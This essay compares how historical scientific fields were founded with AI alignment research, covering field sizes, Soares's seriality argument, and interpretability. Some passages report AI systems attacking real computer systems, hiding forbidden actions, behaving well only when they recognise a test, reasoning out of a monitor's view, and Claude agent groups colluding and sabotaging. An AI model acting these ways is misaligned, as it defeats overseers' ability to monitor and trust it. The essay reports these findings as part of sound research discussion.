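Goenner, in *On the History of Unified Field Theories. Part II*, counts 150 to 170 scientists who worked on unified field theories between 1930 and 1965, roughly a third of them mathematicians. They published 18 papers a year on average, or about 650 in all. Output fell to 4 a year during the Second World War and peaked at 40 a year from 1953 to 1957. Goenner complains that historians and journalists write mostly about Einstein, although Erwin Schrödinger in Dublin, Václav Hlavatý in Indiana and two groups in Paris contributed equal shares.

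These counts are hard to compare with others. Goenner separately estimated that general relativity produced 12 papers a year between 1925 and 1955, which would make it a smaller field than unified field theory. But he also found that in the French Academy's journal, papers on unified field theory never exceeded a fifth of the number on general relativity. His totals for the two fields probably come from bibliographies with different standards.

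The programme produced many equations but almost nothing testable. Goenner finds it puzzling that Einstein and others continued when the signs of a dead end were clear before the 1950s. Part of the explanation is Einstein's reputation, which seems to have attracted most of the young people who joined after the war. Many of them left the subject soon after finishing their doctorates.

Some of the necessary facts were also missing at the start. In the early 1920s physicists knew of only two basic forces, gravity and electromagnetism. They identified the strong and weak nuclear forces in the 1930s, but Einstein kept trying to unify the original two. In the 1960s physicists unified electromagnetism with the weak force and left gravity out. Einstein had given up on the Kaluza–Klein approach to unification in the late 1930s, but it helped lead to the gauge theories that physicists now use for all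 the forces except gravity.

Einstein completed general relativity in eight years, with one or two helpers at a time. He then spent more than thirty years on unified field theory without success, despite a secure post and a series of able assistants. A great founder with plenty of time and independence can therefore still fail. The comparison is imperfect because Einstein was older during the second effort and took little interest in the new particle physics. But Schrödinger and the Paris groups also failed to find a unified field theory, so Einstein's age cannot be the whole explanation.

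### Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics

Nicolas Rashevsky's school in Chicago is a closer match for the phage group. Like Delbrück, Rashevsky was a theoretical physicist who turned to biology, and the Rockefeller Foundation supported both men. *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics* (Abraham, 2004) describes his attempt to give biology general mathematical principles like those of physics.

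His work on cell division is typical. He pictured a cell as a drop of radius r in a liquid that contains food at concentration n₀. If the concentration inside is n, food enters through the surface at a rate of 4πr²h(n₀ − n), and the cell uses it up throughout its volume at a rate of (4/3)πr³qn, where h and q are constants. When the two rates balance,

n = n₀ / (1 + qr/3h)

A larger cell has less food per unit of volume, because volume grows faster than surface area. Rashevsky added the effects of surface tension and calculated the size at which a cell, treated as a drop, would split in two.

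Physiologists at the time also compared cells to drops, but they tested the comparison on sea urchin eggs, while Rashevsky did little or no laboratory work. In 1936 the foundation asked the Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang for an opinion. He complained that the calculations kept reaching points where several assumptions were possible, and that Rashevsky increasingly chose whichever made the mathematics simplest. Rashevsky later wrote on the movement of snakes, the sizes of cities and the interaction of social classes, and he seldom stayed with one model long enough to test it properly.

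Rashevsky's school was always small. In 1937 he had two research assistants and four graduate students. In June 1953 the group had seven full-time members and one part-time member, and the university then cut it to three. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote that it was cut from 20 to 3, probably because he was counting students and assistants. The university blamed its budget, while Rashevsky's former students said he was being punished for refusing to dismiss colleagues accused of communist sympathies. Whatever the reason, the school had by then worked for nearly twenty years without giving biologists a framework they wanted to use. Rashevsky resigned in 1964.

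Rashevsky's influence lasted longer than his theories. In 1943 his journal printed McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model of nerve cells, which later helped found research on artificial neural networks. *Genealogies of organizational closure* also credits him with early work on chemicals that react as they spread, before Alan Turing's better-known theory of how such reactions could form biological patterns. By 1961 a conference on mathematics in biology could attract 102 people (Shmailov 2016). Three of his students founded the field's first professional society in 1973 (Society for Mathematical Biology, *History of the Society*). Abraham concludes that his supporters valued the training centre and the attention he brought to the field more than any particular theory.

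A small, devoted group with training in physics and a patient sponsor is therefore not enough to found a science. The phage group differed most clearly from Rashevsky's in that Delbrück and Luria could test an idea on plates of bacteria within days. A science can also be founded mainly on theory, as population genetics was. Its founders did few experiments, but Fisher could compare his predicted correlations with the biometricians' measurements, while most of Rashevsky's models could not be checked against such data.

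Rashevsky and the leaders of unified field theory published much of their work in journals where they faced no outside review, which may have protected weak ideas. But the lack of outside review does not distinguish the failures from the successes, since Einstein published his four papers of November 1915 through an academy he belonged to.

### Quantum gravity

Quantum gravity is the attempt to reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. The methods that work for the other forces fail here because gravity's effective strength grows with energy. In units where the speed of light and h/2π both equal 1, that strength is

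g = GE²

where G is Newton's constant and E is the energy of the particles. In the most energetic collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, g is about 10⁻³⁰, which is far too small to detect. It approaches 1 at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher. There, the usual calculation needs an endless series of new constants, and physicists would have to measure each one before they could predict anything.

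String theory replaces particles with tiny strings, and one of their vibrations behaves like the massless spin-2 particle that physicists associate with gravity. Loop quantum gravity applies quantum rules to the geometry of space, so areas and volumes come in discrete steps.

The loop quantum gravity and string theory communities are both much larger than Rashevsky's. In 2001 *Introduction to Modern Canonical Quantum General Relativity* gave order-of-magnitude estimates of a hundred people, including students, working on loop quantum gravity and related approaches, and a thousand string theorists. Gilbert and Loveridge gave the same ten-to-one ratio in 2020, and Rovelli's *Loop quantum gravity* (2010) counted about forty research groups working on the theory. Many string theorists also study other problems, so a thousand overstates the effort devoted to gravity alone.

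Growth did not depend on experimental success. In the late 1990s, *Strings, loops and others* reported that about a quarter of the papers in two large sections of the physics preprint archive were on quantum gravity, a higher share than ever before, though no approach had any experimental support.

In lecture notes from September 2026, *Time and causality in quantum gravity*, Anastopoulos writes that some approaches to quantum gravity have generated tens of thousands of papers, but that after more than fifty years none still has a clear claim to be ahead of the others. He compares the field to natural philosophy in Newton's time, when incompatible theories of matter existed side by side, which is close to what Kuhn meant by a field without a paradigm.

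Surveys also show that physicists have no agreed framework for quantum gravity. The 1,675 respondents to the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026) most often answered "no opinion" when asked which candidate was most likely. String theory received 18.9 per cent of answers and loop quantum gravity 12.7 per cent, while 17.7 per cent of respondents thought that gravity is not quantum. In the much smaller *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), 51 per cent either had no opinion or chose "other".

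Whether gravity follows quantum rules is still an open question, according to *Light-Front approach to 4d massless Higher-Spin interactions* (2026). Physicists have proposed tabletop experiments to test this, for example by putting a fairly heavy object into a quantum state. A positive result would show that physicists need a quantum theory of gravity, but it might not show which one.

A large community can work for half a century without founding an accepted theory, but this doesn't show that a smaller one would have done better. The usual explanation for the failure is a lack of data. In 1998 physicists found that neutrinos have mass and astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so Gilbert and Loveridge go too far when they say that fundamental physics has had no truly novel data since the early 1970s. But neither discovery helped anyone choose between string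 theory and loop quantum gravity.

General relativity fits this explanation poorly, because it needed no new measurement. But Einstein could check his final equations against existing measurements of Mercury's orbit. Theories of quantum gravity must meet demanding requirements of mathematical consistency, but physicists have no comparable measurements to check them against.

How people are spread across approaches may matter too. *Light-Front approach to 4d massless Higher-Spin interactions* lists thirteen approaches, but string theory has far more people than most of them. Spreading them more evenly might have produced more independent searches, though without data physicists would still have struggled to choose among the results.

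### What the cases support about founding

About a dozen core contributors can found a theory when the measurements, mathematics and question are all available. Community size alone is a poor guide to whether a field will succeed. Unified field theory had about as many people over its lifetime as quantum mechanics had in its first two years, and Rashevsky's group was about as large as the phage group of 1947.

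The three comparison cases cannot provide a failure rate, because they are famous too. A programme of five unknown people that ended after ten years would probably have left no history to consult. Whether a programme looks like a failure also depends on when it is judged. In 1923, after the failures with helium, a historian could have described the quantum theory of the atom as a dead end, but quantum mechanics arrived two years later. Quantum gravity could still have a similar breakthrough.

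The best explanation for the differences is probably whether researchers had the right inputs and a way to discover their mistakes. The evidence for this is only moderate. A missing input is easy to identify after someone has found the theory, but much harder to identify during the search.

### What they support about consolidation

The case that more researchers speed progress is stronger once a founding theory exists. Quantum mechanics had many researchers and consolidated quickly, while general relativity had few and consolidated slowly. Reverse causation explains part of this contrast, because quantum mechanics attracted researchers with many problems they could solve and test immediately. The genetic code is better evidence, since several laboratories could divide the work of decoding the remaining triplets after Nirenberg's first result.

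People can also do consolidation work before they have a sound theory. Mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations of unified field theory, but Goenner says most had no identifiable physical meaning. The four leading figures wrote books on the theory, and students around the two Paris groups completed about two dozen doctoral theses on it and related subjects. Most physicists had abandoned the theory by the mid-1960s.

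## Arguments from these cases to AI alignment

Some people use the history of science to argue that alignment needs many more researchers. Others use it to argue that extra researchers would hardly help, because the hard part takes decades no matter how many people work on it.

### The field's age and size

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines might one day take control, but few people worked on the problem before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016. The field is therefore about ten years old counting from its name, or about twenty-five counting from its oldest institution. Both ages are within the range of the five waits, which lasted from 8 to 30 years.

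*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the newest head count, from September 2025, estimates the number of full-time equivalents at organisations that work on AI safety. It counts about 620 in technical research and 489 in policy, advocacy and similar work. Technical staff had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate would number nearly 800 by the end of 2026.

Readers who commented on the count thought it was too low, mainly because many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. However, one group appears twice, which inflates the count. The 620 also include people who work on security or model testing, which is not always alignment.

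Counts of published authors are higher. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 people whose papers there were purely about safety. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify papers at ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* roughly estimates that there were at least 100,000 AI researchers in total, about 300 for every safety researcher at the time.

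| | Alignment and AI safety | Quantum mechanics | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 100,000 or more | Just under 1,200 in 1900 | 1,595 in 1909 |
| Active researchers | 620 full-time, or 1,233 repeat authors | Up to 200 by 1927 | About 10 |
| Papers | 1,282 in 2025 | About 200 in eighteen months | A handful a year |

The alignment field already has several times as many people as any of the five communities had when its founding theory appeared. But very few of them work on general theory. In the 2025 head count, the active groups listed under agent foundations, the study of what goals and agents are, have eight people in total. One more group, listed under theoretical research, has four. Some theorists work outside these groups, but if alignment needs a founding theory of this kind, the community working on it may be about as small as Einstein's.

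### The dispute over "preparadigmatic"

Researchers at Dovetail, a small research group, write in *Pre-paradigmatic* that people often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic" because the field has no agreed concepts, theories or methods. They add that researchers roughly agree on which problems need a paradigm. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes a deep split between people who study how models behave and people who study what happens inside them, with little communication between the two groups.

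Researchers disagree even about the goal. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "alignment". Some researchers consider a system aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users want. Others ask whether it makes harmful social trends worse, and others whether a very capable system would pursue aims that people do not want and escape their control. Progress by one standard can be a setback by another. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable but also more competent, which is a setback for anyone who fears a competent system with hidden aims.

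In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey rejects that label for mechanistic interpretability, a large part of the field. Researchers in this area try to work out which computations a neural network performs. Sharkey argues that they inherited nearly all their concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and earlier research on neural networks. For example, they switch off part of a network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists cool or burn a small area of brain.

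In Sharkey's account, the subject has had two smaller paradigms of its own. From about 2012, researchers showed that individual artificial neurons respond to recognisable things, but then they found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things. From 2022 they turned to a method that breaks a network's activity into a larger number of simpler "features". That method now has anomalies too. Using a larger set of features tends to split one feature into several, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey calls this a crisis in Kuhn's sense, which a field can have only if it has a paradigm.

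He grants that the answer changes if interpretability counts as a branch of machine learning, where it had to establish its own facts and standards. His argument is convincing for interpretability, which has about 120 of the 620 people counted. It is less convincing for alignment as a whole, because researchers could share a way of studying networks and still not know what would make a very capable one safe.

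Another critic, writing on LessWrong, objects that the support for Kuhn's scheme comes mostly from the case studies in his own book, and asks for a study that defines a paradigm measurably and tests the idea on data since the 1960s. The objection is fair, since only quantum mechanics among the five founding theories comes close to Kuhn's story of anomalies and crisis. The same critic prefers the Apollo programme as a model, arguing that people in AI safety mostly agree about their goals but are confused about how to reach them. That agreement looks doubtful given the three meanings of alignment.

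A more practical reading of Kuhn is that a paradigm wins when it solves problems that rival camps already consider urgent. On this view, alignment researchers should spend less time explaining their outlook to one another and more finding out what the other camps want solved. The history mostly supports this. Franklin gained followers by explaining the Leyden jar, and Schrödinger by deriving hydrogen's energy levels from an equation that physicists knew how to solve. But good evidence was not always enough, as phage researchers were slow to act on Avery's chemical evidence that genes are made of DNA and accepted the conclusion after an experiment on one of their own standard viruses.

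### Nate Soares's argument

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has made the best-known argument that adding people to alignment research will not be enough. In a 2022 post meant to dissuade colleagues from research that advances AI capabilities along with alignment, he imagined that alignment needs 1,000 more person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people do at the same time. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each, which extra people cannot shorten. The strands can run in parallel, so the work takes at least 25 years.

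On these numbers, four people on the strands and thirty-six on the parallel work would finish everything in 25 years, and adding another person would save no time. Soares expects real fields to be much less efficient. He suggested that the 900 person-years of parallel work might take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. At that efficiency, finishing the parallel work within 25 years would take 720 people, which is about the size of the field now.

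The numbers are only illustrations. The argument behind them, including what he added in 2023, has five premises:

1. Alignment needs new concepts as well as more observations of existing systems.
2. Work on new concepts is mostly serial.
3. It takes many years, and may need a new generation of researchers.
4. Leading alignment researchers do not speed one another up.
5. Little time remains before AI systems become dangerous.

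He concludes that calendar time is worth more than extra labour. In his example, if dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work. The history of these sciences provides no test of the last premise, since none of the founders worked to a deadline.

### Does alignment need new concepts?

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares writes that the prospects for aligning AI smarter than people are quite dim without a "science of artificial minds". Some researchers now doubt that such a science is necessary. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from early 2026, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argued that developers can improve their safeguards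 step by step as models improve.

But Leike also said that the field was still working "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, expected many methods to start failing once models were far more capable than people. The optimists' evidence therefore came from systems that people could still mostly check.

Engineers improved steam engines for a century without thermodynamics, which suggests that alignment research could also progress without a founding theory. But ships' doctors lost a working cure for scurvy because they did not know why it worked. Engineers could try a new boiler and see whether it held, so steam engines are a good guide to alignment only as long as researchers can notice failures and survive them.

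### How serial were the founding theories?

Soares's two examples of serial work are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by equations). He thinks such results need a researcher to retreat to a "mountain lair" for some years and rethink the basic concepts.

General relativity supports part of this. Einstein needed the equivalence principle before he could see that gravity required curved geometry, and he needed that geometry before he could look for field equations. But he published nothing more on gravity for four of the eight years, and for two more he ignored Besso's correct warning about rotation. The steps that had to happen in order may have taken three or four years. Einstein also had Grossmann's help with the mathematics, and Hilbert nearly caught up in five months once the problem was well stated. Grothendieck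 is also a poor example of solitary work. He did most of the work in the 1960s at an institute near Paris, with a busy seminar of students and colleagues.

No founder in the five cases worked on an idea for more than about nine years before publishing it, so a single strand of 25 years has no precedent among them. Soares's better argument for long strands is that a field may have to train people in a flawed framework before anyone can replace it. This is roughly what happened in quantum mechanics. Heisenberg was 11 when Bohr published his model of the atom, learned the old quantum theory as a student, and replaced it at 23. That was twelve years after Bohr's model, so three such rounds would take 36 years. But youth was not essential. Born was 42 when he recognised the matrices in Heisenberg's work, and Schrödinger was 38 when he found another route to the new theory.

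One reply to Soares pointed out that the distinction between serial and parallel work is also less useful if nobody can tell beforehand which is which. In 1922 many physicists thought helium was the problem to solve, but progress came from work on dispersion. Parallel work can also supply what a theorist is missing. Soares classes observation of existing systems as the most parallel work in alignment, and Planck's formula came out of that kind of work, done by laboratory physicists who wanted a better standard lamp.

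### Do leading researchers speed one another up?

In his 2023 post, Soares wrote that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", in the sense that four times as many would finish in about a quarter of the time. He named five people with their own research programmes, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, and judged that none had made the others' work much faster. He thought a good partner and some practical support might double one leader's speed. He had also tried several ways of getting leaders to pursue one direction together, and all had failed.

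If every leader's approach would succeed after exactly thirty years, adding leaders would save no time. Soares acknowledges that real paths differ in length, and that adding people therefore shortens the wait somewhat. The saving could be large. If each path is equally likely to take any length of time between 10 and 50 years, one researcher needs 30 years on average, but the quickest of five needs about 17 and the quickest of twenty about 12. These figures assume that the paths are independent and all eventually succeed. Soares's observation that people each set off in a new direction is evidence of independence, because such people are unlikely to repeat one another's mistakes. His stronger reply is that the first generation may be unable to see the workable path, as nobody could see Bohr's atom before Rutherford found the nucleus.

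The historical record on stacking is mixed. Fisher and Wright argued for decades, and Einstein's main rivals on gravity were pursuing different aims. But Born and Jordan turned Heisenberg's paper into a recognisable theory within sixty days, and Delbrück worked out the mathematics of Luria's experiment in two weeks. In those partnerships, one person had a skill the other lacked, and both wanted the same result. Soares was comparing leaders who wanted different results, so the failures he describes are weak evidence about partnerships like these.

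Such partners may be rare. In a discussion of Soares's post, someone with experience of academic research guessed that even among competent people interested in the same topic, only one pair in 200 to 1,000 would make each other more productive. Ten researchers make 45 pairs, so they would probably include no such match. Six hundred make 179,700 pairs, with between about 180 and 900 matches. No data supports this guess, and most of the possible pairs will never meet. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of people, so failing to find a partner in a very small field is only weak evidence that people in a larger field would fail too.

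### Thirty to forty years

One commenter on Soares's 2023 post claimed that demanding new fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to become normal science. In this account, the founders' ideas are so attractive that young researchers spend their early careers adding details, and serious criticism takes another 20 or 30 years to appear. The commenter could not think of any group that had sped this up.

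The commenter's only evidence was personal observation of new academic fields. The estimate that alignment needs another 25 to 35 years is also miscalculated, because subtracting the field's assumed age of 10 to 15 years from the assumed total of 30 to 40 leaves 15 to 30.

Adding the wait to the years of consolidation gives a rough check.

| Theory | Wait | Consolidation | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
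| Quantum mechanics | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Molecular biology | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Information theory | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Population genetics | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| General relativity | 8 | 45 | 53 |

The five totals average 36 years, which is close to the claim, but only two of them fall between 30 and 40. Consolidation also has no natural end, so choosing other reasonable dates would change every total. If alignment began in 2016 and took as long as these cases did, it would mature between 2032 and 2069. Moving the start to 2000 would put the earliest date at 2016, which has already passed.

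It looks possible to speed up a field. Delbrück's summer course trained physicists in phage work within weeks, and physicists were applying quantum mechanics to molecules and metals within two years of Heisenberg's paper. General relativity took forty-five years partly because physicists neglected it.

### Exceptional people or more people

Some people argue that alignment research has barely had a chance to succeed. A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum counted about 150 people working full time on technical safety, compared with perhaps five a decade earlier, and suggested that solving the problem may take tens of thousands of people several decades. It claimed that thousands of scientists usually struggle for every one who makes a significant breakthrough. The five cases fit that ratio only if the thousands include everyone in the profession.

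A critic replied that companies with a hard technical problem send their best people rather than ten thousand people. He said that leading alignment researchers complained about the time they spent on newcomers, and that the number of promising new directions had fallen as the field grew. He expected that if ten thousand people joined while the field was still confused, they would compete on whatever was easy to measure. Others in the exchange saw many new research groups, but he answered that most were following ideas at least five years old.

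His worry about newcomers has some support. AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 technical graduates in 2026, around three for every established technical researcher, and the field was short of senior people to guide them. Delbrück's course took about thirteen students a year when the phage group had about eight members, or fewer than two students per member. But the course also shows that a few busy founders can train outsiders with little effort if they first agree on standard methods and materials. Alignment has such standards for testing models, but hardly any for theory.

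The case that exceptional people matter is easy to overstate. Its supporters point to traits that Darwin and Einstein shared, such as obsession and a willingness to stay confused for years. One sceptic replied that many people may have been just as obsessed with the wrong thing. Einstein himself is an example, since he spent more than thirty years on unified field theory.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of work. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls technical talent the bottleneck for alignment and looks for more of it in IT consulting firms, using résumés and a work trial of several days. These recruits could test models and build tools, which resembles the work extra chemists did on the genetic code after 1961. A résumé search would probably not have picked out Einstein at the patent office, or the animal breeder in Washington who was about to help found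 population genetics.

### Paying for unconventional ideas

Another argument is that alignment has enough people but they work on professionally safe topics. One research group polled alignment researchers and reported that most did not expect the established approaches to solve the core problems in time. The group blamed career incentives and listed scientists who turned out to be right after their colleagues had rejected them, such as Barbara McClintock, who found that genes can move between chromosomes.

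The group was recruiting people with unusual ideas, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its list leaves out everyone whose rejected idea was wrong, and it simplifies cases such as Alfred Wegener's. Wegener was right that continents move, but geologists had good reasons to reject his mechanism, and plate tectonics later used a different one.

The founding theories show that established institutions can misjudge what matters. Planck and Nernst brought Einstein to Berlin for quantum physics and cared little about his theory of gravity, and Shannon did much of his work on information at home. But both men had a salary that left them free to choose what to work on. Providing such a salary is easier than providing a grant for each odd idea.

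Picking the right idea in advance is much harder. The Rockefeller Foundation backed Rashevsky as well as Delbrück. A funder of alignment theory could ask whether anyone can test a proposed model. Lack of testability was the main weakness of Rashevsky's models, but general relativity would also have done badly on that question before 1915.

### What successes alone can support

A single example can disprove a claim that something never happens. These cases therefore show that a founding theory does not always need thousands of people or a full generation, and that conceptual work can sometimes go faster with help. But the sample includes only successes, and claims about what usually happens need the failures as well. The cases therefore cannot establish a 25-year minimum, a 30-to-40-year schedule or a best size for the field.

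Comparisons within a single case are more useful because they depend less on which theories became famous. Among the phage workers and at Göttingen, a partner with different training saved more time than another person with the same training would have. Laboratories quickly divided up the work of deciphering the genetic code once Nirenberg had a method, whereas the theorists of the RNA Tie Club had made little progress without one. These comparisons support adding people to alignment problems that already have a method. For other problems, they support recruiting a few people from other disciplines and keeping them in regular contact with existing researchers.

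## Where alignment research differs from the historical cases

The founders of the five theories studied atoms, genes and gravity, which didn't change while they worked. Alignment researchers study models that companies replace within months, and they want a safe system more than an explanation. Differences like these affect how well the historical waits of 8 to 30 years serve as a guide. In the table, "too long" means alignment could take less time than those waits suggest, and "too short" means it could take more.

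| Difference | As a guide, the historical waits are probably |
|---|---|
| The goal is a safe system | Too long, if a safe system needs no founding theory |
| Success may be hard to recognise before deployment | Too short |
| Models change within months | Too short |
| Experiments on current models are cheap | Too long for faults that current models already have |
| There may be a deadline | Unaffected, but the average wait matters less |
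| Companies do much of the work | Somewhat too short |
| AI systems do research | Too long for work that people can divide and check, uncertain for founding ideas |

### Does a safe system need a founding theory?

People often build things that work before anyone can fully explain them, so they might build a safe AI system without a founding theory. Some of the researchers who were trying hardest to explain neural networks have recently turned to more practical work.

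For years the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mainly tried to explain neural networks completely by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and Anthropic needed help investigating cases in which AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text was making better progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though the team does not think the tools are reliable enough to be the main defence.

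Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from reverse-engineering networks to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

These decisions are good evidence that a full explanation takes a long time to reach, but weaker evidence that alignment can do without one, because a team with urgent problems might put off even a theory it will eventually need. Giving up a direct attack on a problem can also help produce a theory. Physicists gave up on explaining the helium atom in the early 1920s and turned to work on dispersion, which led to matrix mechanics.

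Some researchers still think networks are easier to explain than they look. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines artificial neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. In one well-known case, a single neuron in a vision network reacted to cars seen from the front and also to the faces of cats. The leading explanation was that a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated things in the same ones, so researchers must untangle it before they can study it. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to weak tools and the design of one early model, InceptionV1. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He finds that they can interpret 99 to 100 per cent of them after later design improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data.

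He offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, a list of what each neuron responds to would not let anyone predict how a model will behave in a new situation. Similarly, biologists mapped genes long before they knew how genes were copied.

A founding theory is probably least necessary when people can test a system under the conditions in which they will use it. It becomes more important the more future systems differ from the ones people have tested.

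### Recognising success

Bohr could check his model's energy levels against hydrogen's known spectrum, and Einstein could check his equations against Mercury's orbit. Alignment researchers have no comparable data for systems that do not exist yet. They worry most about failures by a very capable system with a real opportunity to cause harm, and it is hard to test for those failures safely.

Even for current systems, ordinary testing cannot rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in a million independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about three times in a million. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic's screening system made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 about actions by the company's own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. At that volume, three failures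 in a million would mean about 3,000 a month. The system blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all, but this count excludes any harmful actions it missed.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, used Anthropic's work on it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case study in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

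Researchers can also check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 1890s, the instruments for measuring heat radiation improved while the radiation stayed the same. Alignment researchers, by contrast, may lose one of their best instruments as models improve, although they are building others that read a model's internal activity directly.

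Because of these differences, the time the historical theories took is too short an estimate for alignment. When researchers cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, their field can stay divided for decades, as quantum gravity has.

### Changing models and cheap experiments

In 1926, Heisenberg could use measurements of helium that earlier theorists had failed to explain, because helium atoms had not changed since 1922. Alignment researchers study AI models, which change quickly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At that rate, the length would grow about 23-fold during an eighteen-month project, so the project's results could describe models that nobody uses any more.

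Researchers can reduce this problem by agreeing to keep studying a few older models, much as the phage workers agreed on seven phages. New models also help them tell general patterns from quirks of a single model. If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, researchers spent years explaining tangled structure that came largely from that model's design.

Experiments on current models are easy to run and repeat. A researcher can copy a model exactly, put it in the same situation a thousand times, and change one piece of its internal activity to see what happens. Geneticists who bred flies could not do this with their subjects. This should speed up work on any problem that already appears in current models, and both interpretability teams now prefer such problems.

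Alignment results from one model may not hold for stronger models, or even for several copies of the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents showed coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. It warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent can add up to serious failures in a group. Biology had a milder version of this problem, since Luria and Delbrück's test would have worked less well on many other bacteria.

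### A possible deadline

Some researchers think there is very little time left. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

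"Naive" is her own word, and a trend measured over about a year is a weak basis for such a forecast. But even a deadline several years away would matter. Counting from 2016, the field is ten years old. Of the five founding theories, only general relativity arrived within ten years of the first clear statement of its problem, and extending the count to the end of 2028 adds no others. If the field is dated from 2000 instead, four of the five theories arrived within its current age.

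A deadline does not change how long a theory takes, but it makes the fastest cases more relevant than the average. General relativity was fast partly because mathematicians had already worked out the geometry Einstein needed, and the mathematics that alignment needs may not exist yet. Hurrying can also cause mistakes. Competition with Hilbert led Einstein to publish two sets of equations that he had to correct within weeks. A company that relied on a mistaken theory of safety might not be able to correct it in time.

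The other option is to delay the deadline. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI so that alignment research can keep up. A pause would help most with work that needs calendar time, which is the kind Soares worries about.

### Research inside companies

Companies have the strongest models, the computers to run them and many of the people who study them. They also have reasons to keep results private. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster.

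Like many alignment researchers, Shannon worked for a company, and it let him publish. But AT&T had little to fear from rivals, while AI developers compete with one another and so have more reason to keep results secret. Secret wartime research is a closer comparison. Turing kept quiet about his own measure of information, which did the field little harm because Shannon already had what he needed. Secrecy does more harm when a result requires several people to build on each other's work, as the equations for a rotating black hole did.

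Companies also decide how much alignment research to do. Reuters reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

On balance, secrecy probably makes the waits in alignment research somewhat longer than the historical ones. It should slow consolidation more than the first discovery, because a founder can work alone but other researchers can't build on results they haven't seen. Publishing more would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

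### AI systems as researchers

None of the five communities could add thousands of researchers within a month. AI companies can now do something close to that. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent early in the year, and worked with people on more than 90 per cent. About 30,000 agents were active at any one time on the company's main internal platform. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the tasks measured. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which is a reason for some caution.

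OpenAI describes a similar stage. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could also work on alignment.

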